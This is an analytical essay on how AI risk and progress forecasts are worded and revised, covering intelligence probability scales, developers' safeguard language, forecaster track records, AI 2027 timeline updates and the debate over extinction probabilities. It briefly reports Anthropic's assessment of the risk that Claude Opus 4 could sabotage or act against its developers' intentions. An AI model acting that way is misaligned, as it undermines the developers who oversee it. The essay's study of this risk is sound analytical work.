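The report is clearer when it gives numbers. In a pilot study, researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting skills. Estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but the report does not say whose estimates these were.

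Nobody can derive these percentages from past frequencies, but they show that the typical forecaster in each group considered the event less likely than not, and that the groups' medians differed by a factor of two and a half. They also show a development that would make forecasters more worried. The medians do not show how much people within each group disagreed.

For AI progress as a whole, the report uses four scenarios that it developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on economic policy:

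| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
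| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The report calls all four scenarios plausible and says there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. It gives no probabilities, so a reader might assume 25% for each, much as people could misread the "Equal Chances" label on US seasonal weather maps. But elsewhere the report says that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which makes the first scenario less likely than the other three combined. The Australian government's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists what AI progress "could" do by 2030.

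A government can use the four scenarios without probabilities to look for policies that would work in all of them. But if it has to choose between preparing for a plateau and preparing for rapid acceleration, it needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely. Probabilities would also make the report easier to update. METR's November results suggest that leading models have already passed the level the first scenario describes for 2030, at least in software. Because the report gave no probability for that scenario, readers can't tell how much these results should change its outlook.

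### The scales that officials already use

Intelligence agencies have struggled for decades with likelihood words that people interpret differently. In 1951 US analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that a State Department official had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed fixed ranges for a short list of terms.

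The US intelligence agencies now have a standard, ICD 203, with seven likelihood terms and a probability range for each. *Seven-Point Probability Scale Confirmed* (2026) lists them. In Britain, Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and the UK government says analysts across the intelligence community use an updated version. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current ranges, most of which are approximate.

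| Kent | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
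| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

These scales assign different probabilities to the same words. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but not in an IPCC report, where the term only covers risks up to 10%. A British official used to the yardstick may read "realistic possibility" as nearly even odds, while an AI developer could use the phrase for something far less likely. AI reports that borrow words from one of these scales therefore also have to print the numbers.

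The UK guidance also tells analysts to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making it clear. The International AI Safety Report's warning that manipulation "may increase as capabilities improve" comes close to this pattern.

The UK government says the yardstick's ranges match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible. In Budescu and colleagues' Illinois experiment, people who saw the terms without numbers typically gave "likely", "very likely" and "unlikely" values that fit ICD 203's ranges, but they typically took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, far above the standard's 5–20%. People are therefore most likely to misunderstand the part of the scale that matters most for rare disasters.

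Researchers have also tested the ICD 203 terms. When the probability ranges appeared in brackets beside the terms, readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% without guidance. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could open, or in a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, did not help much.

There is less evidence about officials. An early study of intelligence work suggested that readers of assessments took the terms to mean lower probabilities than the analysts intended, as the State Department official had done in 1951. Dhami (2018) warns that such errors can compound when analysts rely on earlier reports. The same could happen with AI, because the International AI Safety Report draws on developers' statements and governments then summarise the report.

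### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. The relevant threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that, under the policy, Anthropic must also apply the stricter safeguards unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. The company can therefore apply them without proof that a model is dangerous. It decided to apply them to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model required them. If it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, it might remove or adjust them.

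Anthropic described this decision in several ways. The abstract of *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) refers to models facing "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". Later, Anthropic wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model could help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

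"Increasing risk" suggests that a probability has gone up, and "close enough" suggests that the model is near the threshold. "Cannot rule out" means only that Anthropic had failed to exclude a possibility. Suppose a developer applies the stricter safeguards unless it is at least 99% sure that a model is below the threshold. "Cannot rule out" would then cover any chance above 1% that the model has crossed it, and the developer would apply the safeguards whether it thought the chance was 2% or 90%.

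A capability threshold is therefore part of a decision rule, and a developer's choice to apply safeguards reveals little about how likely the model is to be dangerous. A fire service uses a similar rule to decide when to call in an off-duty crew before a storm. If leaving the safeguards off a dangerous model would cause an expected loss 500 times the cost of applying them, a developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2%. A careful developer would often apply them to models it thinks are probably harmless.

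The chance that a model has crossed the threshold also differs from the chance of an attack, because somebody would still have to attempt one, get useful help from the model despite the safeguards, and overcome the remaining practical obstacles.

Some readers will probably infer a much higher probability than the developer means, as they do with "possible". In conversation, people who say they can't rule something out often mean that it is a serious prospect. The International AI Safety Report also lists developers' inability to rule this out under the statement that scientific advances have "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. Readers could easily conclude that tests had found the models dangerous.

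Scientists use similar language about AI in general. In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, an assessment for governments. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science currently "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This would be true whether the probability of such harm was one in a million or one in two. The panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, is more informative because researchers can look for evidence for or against it.

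### "High" capability and "very low" risk

OpenAI's decision rule uses the label "High" for a model that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The company treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that they had reached that level.

When OpenAI rated a model "High" for biological weapons, it was referring to a level of capability, and the rating triggered safeguards meant to lower the risk. A headline reporting the rating would sound like a finding of high risk. In an IPCC report, "high" can describe confidence in a finding, whereas OpenAI applied it to a capability it had not confirmed. A label such as "precautionary safeguards applied" would describe the decision better.

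Developers also use words that sound more like probabilities. In its October 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic still rated alignment risk "very low" in 2026, until it changed the rating to "low" that September.

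If "risk" combines probability and severity, "very low" could mean that a disaster is extremely improbable, or that its probability and severity combined are small. Readers also need to know what the company is comparing the risk with. A one-in-1,000 chance is very low for losing a small bet but far too high for a passenger flight crashing.

The wording matters more when a developer repeats it for each new model. Suppose a developer rates the risk of catastrophe "very low" for 20 models in a row, and the risks are independent. If each model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.2%. If each has a 5% chance, the overall chance is about 64%. Both per-model chances fall within "remote chance", the lowest category of the UK yardstick.

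"Very low" and "cannot rule out" can also describe the same probability. A company that thinks there is a 1% chance of a disaster could call the risk "very low" to reassure people, or say it "cannot rule out" a disaster to sound cautious. Developers have a commercial interest in both phrases, because a very low risk makes a product easier to sell, while a danger they can't rule out suggests that their model is powerful and that they act responsibly.

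Developers also decide what they are ruling out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it applied the third level to Opus 4 and said it had "ruled out" the need for the fourth, which it had not publicly defined. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, the lack of a public definition made the company's conclusion harder to check than readers would expect from the words "ruled out".

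The precaution may still have been more than marketing. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards use some additional computing power and may occasionally affect legitimate requests. A company that accepts such drawbacks gives better evidence that it takes a risk seriously than one that only publishes a warning, but readers still can't infer from this how likely the harm is.

### Are numbers falsely precise?

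The best-known objection to giving probabilities is that they make guesses look like measurements. The UK government explains that British intelligence analysts use words instead of figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so readers could take a percentage to be more precise than it is.

The objection is stronger for AI catastrophes than for most weather. Forecasters have few past cases of rare storms, but a developer that estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe has none. People can also easily repeat figures without their explanations. A journalist can quote the 20% forecast of faster AI progress and leave out that it came from a pilot study and that another group said 8%.

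However, a probability does not have to come from a frequency, as the covered coin shows. When a report leaves out the number, readers still supply one, and the experiments with climate and intelligence terms show that it is often wrong. The yardstick has a numerical range for every term, so the British objection applies to a single figure such as 55%, not to a range such as 55–75%.

Governments already rate the likelihood of events that have no reliable frequency. Britain's National Risk Register includes terrorist attacks and cyberattacks, whose perpetrators can change their plans in response to defences. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and use the yardstick to score the likelihood. Each score is for a reasonable worst-case scenario occurring within a set period, which is two years for malicious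 attacks.

Many statements about AI define neither the event nor the time period. "Catastrophic harm" could mean a hundred deaths or human extinction, and Anthropic gave no time period for its "low" rating. Adding "1%" to such a statement would be falsely precise, because two readers could agree on the number while having different events in mind. Developers should define the event and the period before they give a probability.

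Experts' estimates of the probability of a well-defined event will sometimes still differ by a factor of 100 or more, with human extinction an extreme example. Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 10% gives policymakers information that the word "low" would leave out, because a 10% chance could justify measures that would be excessive at 0.1%.

### Ranges, ratings of the evidence and reasons to change

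British intelligence analysts take a middle course between a single percentage and a vague phrase. They give a likelihood term from the yardstick and rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the quality of their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They then briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

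Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their level of uncertainty, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic did part of this by explaining what would lead it to relax the safeguards, but it gave neither a range nor a rating of the evidence.

A fuller statement about Opus 4, with invented figures, could have read: "It is unlikely (10–30%) that this model, without safeguards, could meaningfully help people with only a basic scientific education develop weapons. The evidence for this estimate is weak. We would lower the estimate if further studies found that the model gave no meaningful help, and raise it if people made much more progress with the model. We are applying the stricter safeguards because a mistake could do great harm." Readers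 could then distinguish the probability, the strength of the evidence and the reason for the decision.

In AI safety reports, "the evidence is weak" is better than "low confidence". The public already has to distinguish low risk from high capability, and the IPCC's separate scales for likelihood and confidence are easy to mix up. An official who reads that a company has "low confidence" in a "low risk" might not know whether to feel reassured.

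AI reports would also need a more detailed scale for small probabilities than intelligence agencies use. The yardstick's lowest category runs from just above zero to about 5%, which is adequate for many political forecasts but far too wide for catastrophic risks. Developers could use ranges such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 over the next year". The experiments on climate and intelligence terms do not show how well officials would understand such small figures, so researchers should test these ranges with officials before developers adopt them.

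Contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree, so no single range would represent them all. The report could ask them how likely a few well-defined events are and print the median, the spread and the number of people who answered. It already includes surveys of forecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute, so this would extend an existing practice.

The main obstacle for developers is that publishing ranges would expose them to criticism. A company can defend "very low" after almost any outcome, but outsiders could compare a range of 0.01–0.1% with their own estimates and ask why they differ. Regulators could request ranges from both the developer and an independent assessor with access to the same evidence, and publish both side by side.

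## AI forecasts and their revisions

Weather forecasters have earned trust because the public can check their forecasts every day. People who forecast AI progress have a much shorter record, and so far they have underestimated it more often than they have overestimated it.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score works for AI forecasts as well as for rain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people predicted developments in 2025. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of a risk from its models:

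| Risk and change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.35² = 0.12 |

The Brier score is the average of these gaps, 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. If OpenAI had left its weapons rating unchanged, the second gap would have been 0.09 and the average 0.12, which would have looked like skill. Three forecasts are far too few to tell skill from luck. The outcomes also depended on OpenAI's decisions, since it has rated models "High" as a precaution.

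A weather service that gives a daily chance of rain for 100 towns makes 36,500 forecasts a year. Neighbouring towns often get the same weather, so there are fewer independent tests than forecasts, but new ones accumulate daily. After a few years, the service has plenty of forecasts of 30% alone and can check how often rain followed them.

Brier scores are comparable only when the questions are the same. Where it rains on 5% of days, someone who says "5%" every morning gets a score of about 0.05 without any skill. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average of 0.146 for a tournament on AI research that the forecasting website Metaculus ran in 2018 and 2019. That is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, but many of the tournament's 100 questions were still open at the time. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that tournament questions are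 specific, time-bound and easy to verify, while the questions behind real decisions often aren't.

### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 subject experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that have since occurred:

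| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. For example, the superforecasters' median estimate was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

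Across all the questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which favored the simple rules.

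*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier test by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress, and the actual scores on the MATH benchmark were near the top of the ranges they had thought possible. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

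The 2025 survey suggests that some forecasters have adjusted. The median forecast for the best year-end score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters guessed too high for one software benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual). They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

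These forecasters were not typical. The survey recruited them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. Accuracy in forecasting next year's test scores may therefore be weak evidence of who is right about when machines will outperform people at every task.

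Some of the clearest underestimates of AI progress have been in mathematics. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. AI reached the Olympiad standard within three years of the 2022 tournament, whose superforecasters had thought this very unlikely. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had also disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) discusses this result among other developments.

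AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two events sound nearly identical, so a journalist could use the same survey to report that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation or not for a century.

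### Few answers, with a common cause

Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute reviewed them. A weather service that makes daily forecasts for ten towns can check that many in four days. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed this, and experts gave 9%.

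The AI questions also tend to come out the same way. Faster progress in AI models contributed to all four results, so treating them as independent makes the forecasts look worse than they were. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives odds of about one in 32,000 that all four results would occur. If a single cause had decided all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The forecasters still underestimated AI progress, but their error was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

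More short-range questions would help. The institute has planned a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' predictions about AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best. Such a record could build trust in forecasts for the next year or two long before anyone can check a forecast for 2040.

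### AI 2027 and the year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race on. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

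"AI 2027" depicted AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Many readers thought Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this to happen that year. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance of it happening, were somewhat later.

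The most likely year in a forecast can be far from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. A scenario's title can name only one year, and readers can fixate on it as people in Punta Gorda fixated on the forecast line for Hurricane Charley.

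The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the lead forecasters' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

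| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the AI Futures Project released a new model of AI progress at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that its forecast had slipped. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". The project objected that several articles had compared the year it previously considered most likely with a new median. Some had also attributed Lifland's settings in the model to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and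 a half years later since April 2025, but the shift seemed to be about three and a half years when measured from 2027, the year in the title of the project's scenario.

The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The headline also presented a forecast about AI abilities as a forecast of when humans would go extinct, though the update gave no date for extinction.

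### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90% of what the scenario predicted and moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. It admitted that some predictions had been wrong, including one that China would have consolidated its AI companies' work by mid-2026.

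The August update also changed what the dates referred to. The forecasters had never agreed whether to predict what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, so some had done one and some the other. They now all assume that nobody slows it down. If a government did so, that would therefore not prove the forecast wrong. Dates from before and after August may also not refer to the same thing.

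On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. The term means roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

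Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the effect of AI on research was five months ahead of the scenario instead of behind it. But METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

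Nine days later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline saying that "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives the early end of a range without the late end or any probability. Superintelligence is also a later milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. Within ten months, headline readers had seen one expert's timeline delayed and then read that superintelligence might be a year away.

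### How one assumption moves a date by decades

The AI Futures Project's first model of this kind relied heavily on METR's time horizons. In his January note for METR, Kwa warned that changing a single parameter in the model could move the forecast date of the first "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050. An AI system counts as an Automated Coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

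The parameter describes whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If every later doubling also takes six months, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in five years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, it grows about 150-fold. If each takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, because the doubling times add up to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. A few years of noisy data can't distinguish these cases well.

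Partly for this reason, the project added two other methods in August, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second method, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled coding speed, that the gain beyond normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.04 times as fast, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

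All the methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### How people react when a forecast changes

Weather and climate forecasts change often, so psychologists have studied how people interpret the changes. *When probabilities change* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) describes a "trend effect": after a revised forecast raises or lowers the probability of an event, people expect later revisions to move it further in the same direction.

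In one experiment, 78 Norwegian students considered three mountains that all had a yellow, or moderate, rating for landslides. About two-thirds thought residents would be more worried where the rating had risen from green than where it had fallen from red. The students had to rank the mountains, so they could not say residents would be equally worried. But the direction of the change also affected answers when people gave numbers freely. Americans were told that the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 was now 70%. Most who had seen it rise from 60% expected the next forecast to be higher, and most who had seen it fall from 80% expected a lower one. It made little difference whether a scientist or a computer had produced the forecast.

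A good forecaster's revisions should not be predictable in this way. If a forecaster says 70% today but expects to say 80% next month, today's forecast should already be higher than 70%. Next month's figure may well differ, but the possible rises and falls should balance.

A reader who learned in January 2026 that experts had "delayed" AGI would probably have expected more delays, but the next two updates moved the dates earlier. Someone who saw only the November update might now expect the dates to keep getting earlier. Forecasters can discourage readers from assuming a trend will continue by explaining what evidence caused a revision and what would reverse it. Comparisons may also help. In an experiment on earthquake risk, people who saw a single city were about as worried when its risk had risen to 35% as when it had fallen to 45%, but those who saw the cities together worried more about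 the 45% risk.

Revisions to AI forecast dates may not affect people the way revisions to landslide ratings do. Researchers could test this by showing people the same current forecast with different earlier forecasts. So far, the American public seems to have reacted little to the swings in forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls its prediction of public attention to AI its biggest error, though it now doubts that its survey question was a good measure. People can be quite worried about AI without calling technology the country's most important problem.

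### Should forecasters change their dates gradually?

Hurricane forecasters often move the official forecast track only part of the way towards the latest model results. Those results may shift east in one run and back west in the next, and following every shift would give coastal residents contradictory messages.

Revising a forecast gradually is honest when the new evidence may be unreliable, but not when the aim is to look consistent. If a forecaster's median date for an AI capability is 2030 and possibly unreliable evidence points to 2027, the best estimate may be 2028 or 2029. But a forecaster who believes 2027 and publishes 2029 for the sake of consistency is giving readers a date that the forecaster already expects to revise.

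Opinion about AI changes enough to justify some caution. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts expected AGI later, but the mood had reversed by the time he released it. Yet an index combining about 40 benchmarks showed AI improving steadily from September 2024 onwards, at a faster pace than before. Forecasters who gave less weight to the current mood would have had less to revise.

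Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all five would go the same way about one time in 16. This is only weak evidence that he adjusted too slowly, since anyone who looks for a run can find one. A hurricane forecaster who adjusts too little can correct the track six hours later, but AI forecasters may not publish again for months, and a government may need years to pass a law.

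Forecasters can justify revising AI forecasts gradually if they doubt the new evidence, but not if they are protecting their reputations. Lifland and colleagues were right to publish what they believed in November. They could have made the change easier to judge by saying how far the date would move if METR's estimate turned out to be 1.3 instead of 2. Each update should also give the chance of reaching the same milestone by the same years, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035, alongside the previous figures. Journalists would then be less likely to compare one forecast's most likely year with another's median.

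### The dispute over extinction probabilities

A forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive can eventually be checked, but nobody would be left to check a forecast of human extinction that came true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 article in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They believe a state owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

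One way to estimate a probability is from past cases, as car insurers do with accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no suitable precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and experts disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

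Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record can't settle the disagreement, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. If a one-in-a-million event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 on the Brier score. A forecaster who said 60% instead of 70% about an everyday event that did happen loses 0.07, 700 times as much. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that they never go below 1%. They calculate that if the questions covered every probability from 0 to 100%, it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to distinguish the two reliably.

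That number is so large because almost all the questions in the example are ordinary. A test made up of rare events would expose the exaggeration much sooner. If someone gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and 1% was right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened. The more serious difficulty is that skill at judging rare bank failures or floods may not carry over to AI.

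The tournament's later results support their doubts about track records. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. But the results also weaken their claim that superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk deserve more weight than AI experts', because the experts were less wrong on the four AI results in the table.

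Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. This misses much of their argument, because they largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events but object to governments acting on numbers that nobody can justify. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and can complement scenarios and other tools. This argument is convincing for AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, but much less so for extinction.

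Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the blog's earlier name. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they can be confident about what would raise the risk if it is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, but someone who thinks a mistake could be irreversible may place it on the developers, and a probability estimate cannot resolve that disagreement.

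Officials can still make decisions without agreeing on a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) promotes ways to handle uncertainty that don't require analysts to guess the probability of catastrophe. One simple option is the rule a fire service can use to decide when to call in an off-duty crew. If a measure is worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of extinction, at least half of the tournament's superforecasters and three-quarters of its AI experts gave estimates high enough to justify it. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, most people in both groups gave estimates too low to justify it, and its supporters would need better evidence than a survey of opinions.

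## Tornado warnings and false alarms

The US National Weather Service soon finds out whether a tornado warning was right, which nobody can do for a forecast of human extinction. About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. Weather officials have long worried that these will lead people to stop taking shelter. Researchers have looked for this "cry wolf" effect in casualty records, surveys and experiments, with conflicting results.

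### Counting false alarms and missed tornadoes

Forecasters make an error when they warn of a tornado that doesn't come, and also when a tornado comes without a warning. For 100 warnings at the usual US false alarm ratio, the count would look roughly like this:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 25 | 75 |
| No warning | 11 | Not counted |

The Weather Service tracks two measures of these errors, whose formulas appear in Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*:

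false alarm ratio = false alarms / all warnings = 75 / 100 = 75%

probability of detection = tornadoes with a warning / all tornadoes = 25 / 36 = about 69%

The 75% is the national average from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The 11 missed tornadoes roughly match the record for 2011, when forecasters gave advance warning of 70% of tornadoes (Brooks and Correia, 2018, *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*).

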